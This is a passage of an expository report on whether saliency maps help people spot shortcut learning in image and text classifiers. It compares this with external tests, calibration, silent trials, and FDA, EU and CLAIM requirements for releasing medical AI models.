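Another way to measure people's judgment is to let them change the model and see whether it improves. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark words that the worse newsgroup classifier should not use, and retrained it without them. After three rounds, the classifier did much better on the websites, which the workers had never seen. The rounds took less than 11 minutes of work in total for each worker's series of retrained classifiers. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. About 200 words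 were removed on average, and at least half of the workers had chosen 174 of them.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, tried something similar with images. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "harbor", and then predicts the class from those scores. Six users reviewed the concepts of two such models and picked out those that seemed spurious. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where a model can use the background as a shortcut to predict the kind of bird.

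| | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Chosen concepts deleted | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Retrained using the users' choices | 79.4% | 51.9% |

The users' choices were good enough to guide a successful repair, although the last figure varied a lot between sessions (standard deviation 16 points). Deleting the concepts without further training made one model worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this model had few other useful concepts, so a person can correctly identify a model's problem but choose the wrong fix.

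When a language model instead of people chose the concepts for the Post-hoc CBM, accuracy after retraining was 58.3%, no worse than with human choices. Recognising that a concept such as "harbor" is irrelevant to a bird's species may therefore not require much expertise. The users also knew they were looking for spurious concepts. The experiment can't show whether they would have thought to look for them, or whether they would have released the original model.

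### Ready to sell?

In their 2020 study of debugging tests, Adebayo and colleagues asked a question closer to whether a model should be released. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, four breeds at a time, with the predicted breeds and saliency maps. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason by choosing from four prepared answers or writing their own.

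One model was sound. Another had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, so that beagles were always in a canyon and chihuahuas against a blue sky. The participants saw this model's predictions for photographs with the same backgrounds. The median ratings depended on the saliency method:

| Model | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
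| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the typical participant would have sold the sound model and held back the faulty one. With integrated gradients, participants could not tell the two apart, and on average they rated the faulty model slightly higher (3.05 compared with 2.81). A developer who chose integrated gradients for its mathematical properties might therefore give a release committee maps that don't help it tell a sound model from a faulty one.

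The other three faults were a top layer reset to random weights, training on random labels, and a sound model being given breeds it had never seen. People rejected these models more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2 for the one trained on random labels, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely primarily on predictions even when they have saliency maps.

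That conclusion fits those three faults, but maps are hardly needed to detect them. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, point out that ordinary performance measures are enough to catch faults that make predictions wrong, such as randomised weights. The model that relied on backgrounds is the relevant case for a release check, because its predictions looked fine. Most people who rated it did refer to the maps, saying that these did not highlight the part of the image they expected. This is the study's best evidence that saliency can help, though some participants still recommended the model.

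The study had no group that judged the models without maps. Some participants may have noticed from the images alone that every beagle was in a canyon, or marked the model down because the backgrounds looked pasted in. Adebayo and colleagues add that dog breeds are familiar, and that people might use the maps differently in a task where they can't recognise a wrong answer themselves.

### With and without a warning

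Adebayo and colleagues added the missing group in their 2022 study, which also contains the planted hospital tags and blurred backgrounds. They asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, again on a scale from 1 to 5. They warned a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the others. About half had trained a model before. The 200 included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the subject.

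The participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions. The first, SmoothGrad, produces saliency maps. The second, TCAV, measures how strongly a model's score for a class responds to a concept, such as floppy ears, defined with example images. The third, influence functions, lists the training images that most affected a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
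|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV explanations gave the faulty model a median rating below 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, without a warning, none of the explanations enabled people to detect the fault. That is correct under their definition of detection, which requires people to reject the model conclusively.

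But the table can also be read more favourably to saliency. Without explanations or a warning, people rated both models 4. With SmoothGrad, the faulty model dropped to 3 while the sound model stayed at 4, with or without a warning. The result for the faulty model was statistically significant only for people without a warning. TCAV also produced a one-point gap in both groups. The warning lowered the ratings of both models by a point, so it made people stricter but no better at telling the models apart.

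The warning alone did not help. It gave people a reason to be suspicious, but those who saw only predictions had nothing to check, and they rated the faulty model higher (4) than the sound one (3).

Whether a median rating of 3 prevents a bad release depends on the company's release rule. If the company releases a model unless reviewers reject it with a median of 2 or less, showing them SmoothGrad maps would not have stopped the faulty model. If the company requires a median of at least 4, SmoothGrad maps would have led to the right decision about both models, while predictions alone, without a warning, would have let the faulty one through. Under the same rule, TCAV with a warning would have blocked the sound model as well as the faulty one. A developer who shows maps to reviewers should therefore require a clear yes before release, and run more tests if the answer is "not sure".

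These are medians of whole numbers, so a few people near the middle could account for a one-point gap. A panel's median is also steadier than one reviewer's opinion, and many release decisions depend on one or two people.

### Professionals can trust the tools too much

Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how data scientists use two tools for explaining models. One was InterpretML's version of generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, so users can inspect each one. The other was a software package for SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 others use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more.

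According to Jude (2020), a student who summarised the study for a university class, the main result was that data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. The danger is that a developer may stop checking a model because its explanation looks orderly. Experience of building models does not seem to be enough to prevent this.

The study is only indirect evidence about saliency alignment, because its tools are mostly used on tabular data and it did not compare image maps with marked regions. An overlap score could reduce over-trust by drawing attention to suspicious cases, or increase it by attaching a precise number to a doubtful map. The studies of Shared Interest don't show which effect is stronger, because none compared users who had the scores with users who had only the maps.

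A more faithful explanation might not solve the problem. Adebayo and colleagues summarise an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it hard to spot the mistakes of a linear model that predicted house prices, even though they could see its coefficients, which describe a linear model completely. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which saliency maps helped people with image tasks no more than the most similar training images did. Those images are easy to find, so a developer could show them to reviewers alongside the saliency maps.

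### Why the results differ

The size of the fault explains part of the disagreement. Snow and whole backgrounds fill much of a photograph, so a map that highlights them is hard to misread. A small tag is easier to overlook, and a viewer may not recognise a blurred background as a fault even when the map highlights it.

How often the fault appears among the examples matters at least as much. Idahl and colleagues point out that experimenters often show people only inputs that contain the fault, which a developer couldn't do without already knowing what the fault is. To illustrate the problem, they removed every negative review containing "movie" from a collection of film reviews, so that the word became a shortcut for "positive". A model trained on the rest got only 47.5% right on test reviews containing "movie", but fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained it. Someone who read ten random reviews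 would have a more than 70% chance of seeing none with the shortcut, and the maps for those reviews would look normal. In the husky study, by contrast, all ten photographs gave evidence of the fault.

This is the strongest argument for sorting, and Ribeiro and colleagues have some direct evidence for it. In the newsgroup experiment, they chose the six messages either at random or with an algorithm that covers as many important words as possible without repetition. Workers who saw the algorithm's selection identified the better classifier much more often. Sorting by overlap should help similarly if the shortcut lies outside the marked region, but none of these studies ran an equivalent test. Such a test would give two groups the same model and maps, sorted for one group and shuffled for the other.

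Sorting can also make a sound model look bad. Suppose its maps miss the mole in 3% of 1,000 photographs, perhaps because of LIME's random masking. A reviewer who starts with the lowest scores will see 30 bad maps in a row. The dermatologist rejected the melanoma model because of the number of suspicious photographs, but such a number means little without the total, so reviewers should see both.

Warnings can be less obvious than the one in the 200-person study. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students how the classifier told wolves from huskies, which encouraged them to look for a rule before they had seen a map. Enouen and Galhotra told their users to look for spurious concepts. A reviewer who is only asked "does this look right?" gets no such help, so it is better to ask reviewers to write down which feature they think the model relies on and whether that feature will be present when the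 model is used.

Expertise has a less consistent effect. Participants in the husky study had studied machine learning and did well, but so did the crowd workers, who knew only that words like "Posting" have nothing to do with religion. Data scientists over-trusted tools made for data scientists. Knowledge of the subject may help more than knowledge of machine learning when the task is to spot an irrelevant feature. The dermatologist's interest in the surrounding skin shows why a reviewer also needs someone who understands the saliency method. Because the studies used different tasks, comparing them can only suggest that two reviewers, one with each kind of knowledge, would do better than either alone.

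### Developers and their own models

None of these experiments asked developers to judge a model they had built and meant to release. The 51 researchers and practitioners in the 200-person study rated models that Adebayo and colleagues had trained, and the dermatologist was a possible user. The SIS researcher came closest, since the beer-review networks were from their own earlier paper. But they were mainly judging their saliency method, had no release to decide on, and had nothing at stake if the networks were poor.

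It is hard to predict from the other results how developers would do. They know their training data, so they might recognise a hospital tag that a stranger would ignore, and they can test a suspicion with an insertion test, which participants in these studies could not. But developers also want the model to pass, and giving it a 2 may mean repeating months of work, whereas participants who played quality testers lost nothing by doing so. Familiarity with the data can also make an artifact seem normal, as the SIS researcher's overlooked annotation errors suggest.

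A company with several teams could test whether seeing a model's saliency helps people judge its readiness. Someone outside the teams would plant a shortcut in the training data of some models and record which ones. Each team would train its model and decide whether to release it. Half the teams would see saliency maps and overlap scores, and the other half would see only accuracy figures. The organiser would then compare the decisions with each model's accuracy on data without the shortcut, and stop any faulty model before it reached users. To make the incentives realistic, the teams would need deadlines and could not know in advance that their data might be faulty. They would still have to agree beforehand to take part in this general kind of experiment, which might itself act as a mild warning.

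## What other evidence does a decision to release need?

Judging whether a model is ready requires a specific claim about one version of it, which names the use, the population, and a limit on each kind of error. For the mole classifier, part of the claim might be that it will classify no more than 5% of melanomas at the two clinics as benign. Counting missed melanomas among patients like those at the clinics gives direct evidence for this. Saliency alignment is only indirect evidence, because a model can rely on the mole and still misclassify it.

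To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the model misses fewer than 5% of melanomas, a developer needs to test it on 59 melanomas with no misses, 93 with one miss or 124 with two. If one photographed mole in 100 is a melanoma, the developer would have to photograph about 9,300 moles to find 93 melanomas.

### Pneumonia networks at three hospitals

An external test uses data from places that supplied none of the model's training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran such tests with 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The hospital-recognising classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe comes from this study. They trained the same kind of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. The table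 shows AUC on patients whose X-rays were not in the training data.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A small external test can easily miss a real problem. The networks trained at one hospital did clearly worse at the other, but their drops at Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia cases, were not statistically significant. The NIH network's confidence interval at Indiana runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with either a ten-point fall or a small rise.

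The 0.931 in the last row is misleading, because the same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 at the individual hospitals. The gap comes from the difference in pneumonia rates. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. AUC measures how often a model ranks the ill patient higher in a random pair of one ill and one healthy patient. At those rates, about 73% of the pairs in the combined test match an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital ranks all of those pairs correctly and guesses on most of the others. Zech and colleagues tried this rule, and its AUC was 0.861.

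To test whether the networks had learned the same shortcut, the group built five training sets, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
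| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A developer who saw only the middle column would have chosen the network that did worst at Indiana. The ranking of the networks in the lower four rows at Indiana is uncertain, again because of the 39 cases, but all four did significantly worse there than at the hospitals that supplied their training data.

Saliency would have revealed only part of this. The group trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, which an overlap check might well have caught. But when the group divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Painting out the tokens would have left most of the shortcut in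 place, including any part of it over the lungs.

The practical effect is easier to see from false alarms than from AUC. For each test, the group set the network's threshold to catch at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. In the combined test, the network trained on both hospitals cleared 70.6% of the patients without pneumonia. At Indiana it cleared only 23.0%, and just 1.3% of the patients it flagged had the disease. The group needed Indiana's labels to set the threshold there. A developer who reuses a threshold from the training hospitals doesn't know in advance how many cases it will catch at a new hospital.

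In 2023, *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* found a similar problem when it repeated its experiments with four standard networks on a second hospital's collection of children's X-rays. One network's average F1 score fell by 0.19, and its score for viral pneumonia fell by 0.32. The second hospital also established the diagnosis differently, so differences in labelling may explain part of the fall.

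Overlap can also change between sites, as it did between Stanford and the Vietnamese hospitals in Chapagai and colleagues' study. A developer who measures overlap on images from their own site therefore needs to test both overlap and accuracy on images from other sites.

An external test measures the combined effect of all the differences at the new site, including those no one anticipated. It does not identify the cause of a bad result, and a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of how the model will perform at another.

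### Equal test scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a problem that is less obvious than all versions of a model failing together at a new hospital. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave very differently in use, and the developer can't tell from the held-out results which one they have.

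The toy network that sorted stars from moons is a small example, because several rules fitted its images equally well. Training produces a network that uses one of those rules or a mixture of them, and which it uses can depend on things the developer considers irrelevant, such as the random starting weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains the mole classifier ten times, changing only the random seed. Every copy gets between 89% and 91% right on held-out photographs, but between 70% and 88% on photographs from a new clinic. Distribution shift causes the average drop in accuracy, while the 18-point spread comes from underspecification. The developer would normally keep one of the ten copies more or less at random, without knowing where in that range its accuracy at the clinic would fall.

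This is the strongest reason to look beyond test accuracy, and it supports both saliency checks and external tests. Han and Kim's three copies of one heart model had nearly equal errors, but their saliency overlapped the ground truth by different amounts. Saliency can therefore reveal a difference that accuracy doesn't, but it can't show which copy will do best at the new clinic.

A developer can measure the spread by scoring several copies of the model on the external data. If the scores are similar, the training data have probably determined the behaviour that matters at that site. If they differ, the developer can keep the best copy but needs fresh external data to estimate its accuracy, because the highest score is partly luck. An external result, like an overlap score, applies only to the exact version tested.

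### Later patients, subgroups and calibration

A developer who can't get data from another hospital can at least test on later patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, took a network they had built with X-rays from 9,860 patients and tested it on a more recent set of 5,893. A test like this picks up changes in the disease, the patients and the equipment, which saliency maps of the old images can't show, but it misses anything that stays the same at that hospital.

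The Mount Sinai data contain a shortcut that would probably also be present in next year's X-rays. Inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two departments apart without error, and because pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), it could use the scanner as a shortcut within one hospital. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversed images only when they looked through them by hand.

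Results by subgroup would have helped here, since a model gains nothing from identifying the department when the developer scores each department separately. They also show which groups the model gets wrong more often. *Inequity in imaging*, a 2025 statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, warns that a tool will perform better for the group it was trained on than for others. Saliency can look equally good in both groups, because a network may rely on the mole in every patient and still be worse at recognising melanoma on dark skin.

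The developer can split results by subgroup, such as skin tone or camera model, only if the clinic recorded that information. Small subgroups are also a problem, for the same reason as Indiana's 39 cases.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual rates. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% chance of pneumonia should have it. A plot of the actual rate against the predicted one should have a slope of 1. In Zech and colleagues' tests, the slopes ranged from 0.047, for the network trained on Mount Sinai data and tested on NIH data, to 10.4, for the network trained on NIH data and tested on Mount Sinai data. With a slope of 0.047, a rise of ten percentage points in the predicted probability went with a rise of about half a point in the actual rate.

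Differences in how common the disease is can produce errors of this size without any change in how it looks. If π₁ is the disease rate where the model learned and π₂ the rate where the clinic uses it, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

When 34.2% of people in the training data are ill but only 1.0% are ill where the model is used, a reported probability of 50% should be about 1.9%. A doctor who acted on the 50% without correcting it might treat dozens of healthy people for each ill one.

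Saliency can't reveal this fault, and for some methods we can prove it. The correction subtracts the same number from every patient's log-odds, which doesn't change the gradient, so plain gradients and integrated gradients of the log-odds give exactly the same maps before and after. AUC doesn't change either, because the patients stay in the same order.

A well-calibrated model can still be unfit for release. A model that gives every patient the clinic's average rate is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A model can also be right on average while overstating the risk for one group and understating it for another, so the developer should check calibration within subgroups too.

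### Silent trials and monitoring

All of these tests use prepared collections, usually with blurred or incomplete images removed. In a silent trial, the model runs on every new case at the clinic, but clinicians don't see its answers and treat patients as before. The developer later compares the answers with the diagnoses. Unlike a saliency check on a prepared sample, this tests the whole system, including the camera, the software that passes on the photographs and the handling of unexpected inputs, such as an X-ray in reversed colours.

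A silent trial takes time. If each clinic photographs 20,000 moles a year and one in 100 is a melanoma, a single clinic will need five to six months to supply 93 melanomas.

A decision to release also needs a way to find the cancers that dermatologists missed. Dermatologists usually send a mole for laboratory examination only if it looks suspicious. If the model flags a melanoma that the dermatologist dismissed, the model's correct answer will appear in the records as a false alarm. If both dismiss it, the model's error will appear as a correct clearance. The developer can reduce this problem by having someone re-examine a random sample of the moles that weren't removed.

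Nobody acts on the model's answers in a silent trial, so it doesn't test how people will use them. *Inequity in imaging* cites studies in which wrong AI output led radiologists to wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and other chest findings. The next step is a study that compares the same readers with and without the model. If the released product will display saliency maps, the readers in the study should see them too.

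After release, the developer has to keep measuring, because patients, cameras and habits change. Some changes can be detected quickly, without waiting for a diagnosis, such as a jump in the share of photographs that the model calls suspicious or a new camera in the image files. Missed cancers are discovered slowly and in small numbers. A model that misses 5% of a clinic's 200 melanomas a year will miss two or three in an average quarter. If the rate doubles, the average rises to five, but about one in nine quarters would have five or more misses even if nothing had changed. Monitoring can limit the harm from a bad release, but only after some patients have been harmed, so it is a poor substitute for testing beforehand.

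### What regulators and checklists ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI systems that count as medical devices. Its draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued for comment that January, recommends most of the evidence described above. Under the draft, test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the people who build the model should have no access to the test data. The draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Developers should also set their criteria for success in advance, give confidence intervals, and report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment. They should explain any difference between the version they tested and the version they release, which is good protection against underspecification.

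These are recommendations, and the draft allows some flexibility. A developer needs enough patients for a statistically firm subgroup result only when making a specific claim about that subgroup. The agency generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that reach the market by showing equivalence to an existing device, but it encourages developers to have a plan. Separate final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers planned updates.

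Under the draft's advice on labelling, developers should explain any visualisations they use to add context to the model's output. The advice on performance calls for measured results on independent data, which a saliency map would not provide.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance and monitoring after release. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The later date would most likely apply to the mole classifier. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that developers can skip the duplicate duties. Its guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template,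 is due a month later.

A system already on the market before the new duties start to apply to it need not meet them until its design changes significantly. A developer who releases the mole classifier in early 2028 may therefore have to meet them only after a major revision. This is a reason not to use the legal date to decide when the evidence is needed.

The 2026 regulation lists poor accuracy or robustness separately from lack of transparency among the risks that the duties address. Saliency maps might help a developer with transparency, but they don't measure accuracy, so a developer can't use them to meet the duties on accuracy.

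Journals and researchers use checklists to make sure papers describe how studies were done. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) has 44 items, which a panel of 72 specialists helped to revise. Under the checklist, authors should describe their external test or justify its absence, report results for subgroups and analyse the model's errors. If possible, they should also evaluate the model on new patients as they arrive. The checklist recommends the term "reference standard" instead of "ground truth", which implies that someone knows the absolute truth.

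Under CLAIM, authors who use a method to explain their model should give its settings and describe how they validated it in that study. For saliency, an overlap score would be weak validation, since it shows only that the maps look plausible. Results from a randomised copy of the model, or from a copy with a planted shortcut, would be stronger.

Saliency doesn't count as evidence of performance under any of these provisions, but following a checklist doesn't guarantee that evidence either. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of AI for finding inflammation around dental implants, scored its studies against the CLAIM checklist. The studies averaged 73.3% and the best reached 82.5%, but none had tested its model on external data. Only one reported any method for explaining its model. A developer's compliance percentage may therefore hide the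 lack of external testing, which is the most important item.

### Does explanation add anything to rigorous validation?

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations add little once a medical model has passed rigorous validation. *To explain or not to explain?* details the view that clinicians care more about whether a system works than how it works, provided its outputs have been shown to be accurate. Some experiments suggest that explanations make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Clinicians may also mistake an association in an explanation for a cause. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, adds that explanation methods are unstable and often unfaithful to the model, so they can introduce further uncertainty.

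Much of this is right about showing explanations to clinicians, but a developer who uses saliency before release is looking for faults that the test data can't expose because the training data have the same faults. The FDA's draft gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler, and warns that such patterns are particularly hard to identify when the validation data contain them too.

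External data don't always solve this, because some shortcuts exist at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. X-rays with the diagnosis often show the tube, and a network may learn to detect that instead of the collapse. Suppose 80% of the collapsed-lung X-rays in every hospital's archive show a tube, and almost no other X-rays do. A network that detects only tubes would catch 80% of the cases in every external test, but none in an emergency department where patients haven't been treated yet.

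A saliency map could reveal the problem with this network before release by highlighting the chest tube. Someone would have to look at the maps, because the tube runs into the space around the lung and could lie inside the marked region, where the overlap score might not flag it. An insertion test, or a separate count for patients without tubes, would then show whether the network relies on the tube.

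Defenders of validation can rightly reply that a test on treated patients was never rigorous for a tool meant for untreated ones. A test on the right patients would have caught the fault without any maps, but the developer would have needed to know which difference between patients mattered. Saliency is useful here because it can suggest a subgroup that nobody had thought to count. When deciding on release, however, developers should give direct evidence from the right patients, if available, more weight than any map.

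### Combining the two results

In the table below, an external result is "within the limit" only if the upper end of its error interval does not exceed the limit, both for the whole population and for each subgroup in the claim. The overlap check is "clean" if the saliency method passed its own tests on this model and the lowest-scoring images showed nothing odd. If the method failed those tests, the developer has no saliency result and should decide from the other evidence.

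The saliency maps and the external test can conflict in two ways. If the maps look clean but the model fails the external test, the external result should take priority, because it measures errors directly and good overlap is only weakly linked to accuracy under shift. If the maps look suspicious but the external result is good, the model may be using sensible context, or the external site may share the shortcut. The developer then has to find out whether the highlighted feature will be present for every patient in the named use.

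| Overlap check | External test | Reasonable decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Within the limit | Prepare for release in the named use | Run a silent trial, study how readers use the model, then release with monitoring |
| Clean | Over the limit | Hold back | Compare scanners, disease rates and labels at the two sites. Recalibrate or retrain, then test on fresh external data |
| Clean | Missing or too small | Hold back from patient care | Collect cases from the intended site, if necessary through a silent trial |
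| Suspicious | Within the limit | Hold back until the cause is clear | Run an insertion test and score patients without the feature separately. If both are within the limit, continue as in the first row |
| Suspicious | Over the limit | Hold back | Use an insertion test to see whether the feature explains the failure. Repair the model and repeat both checks on fresh data |
| Suspicious | Missing or too small | Hold back | Run the insertion test first, because it needs no new patients. Collect external data once the model passes |
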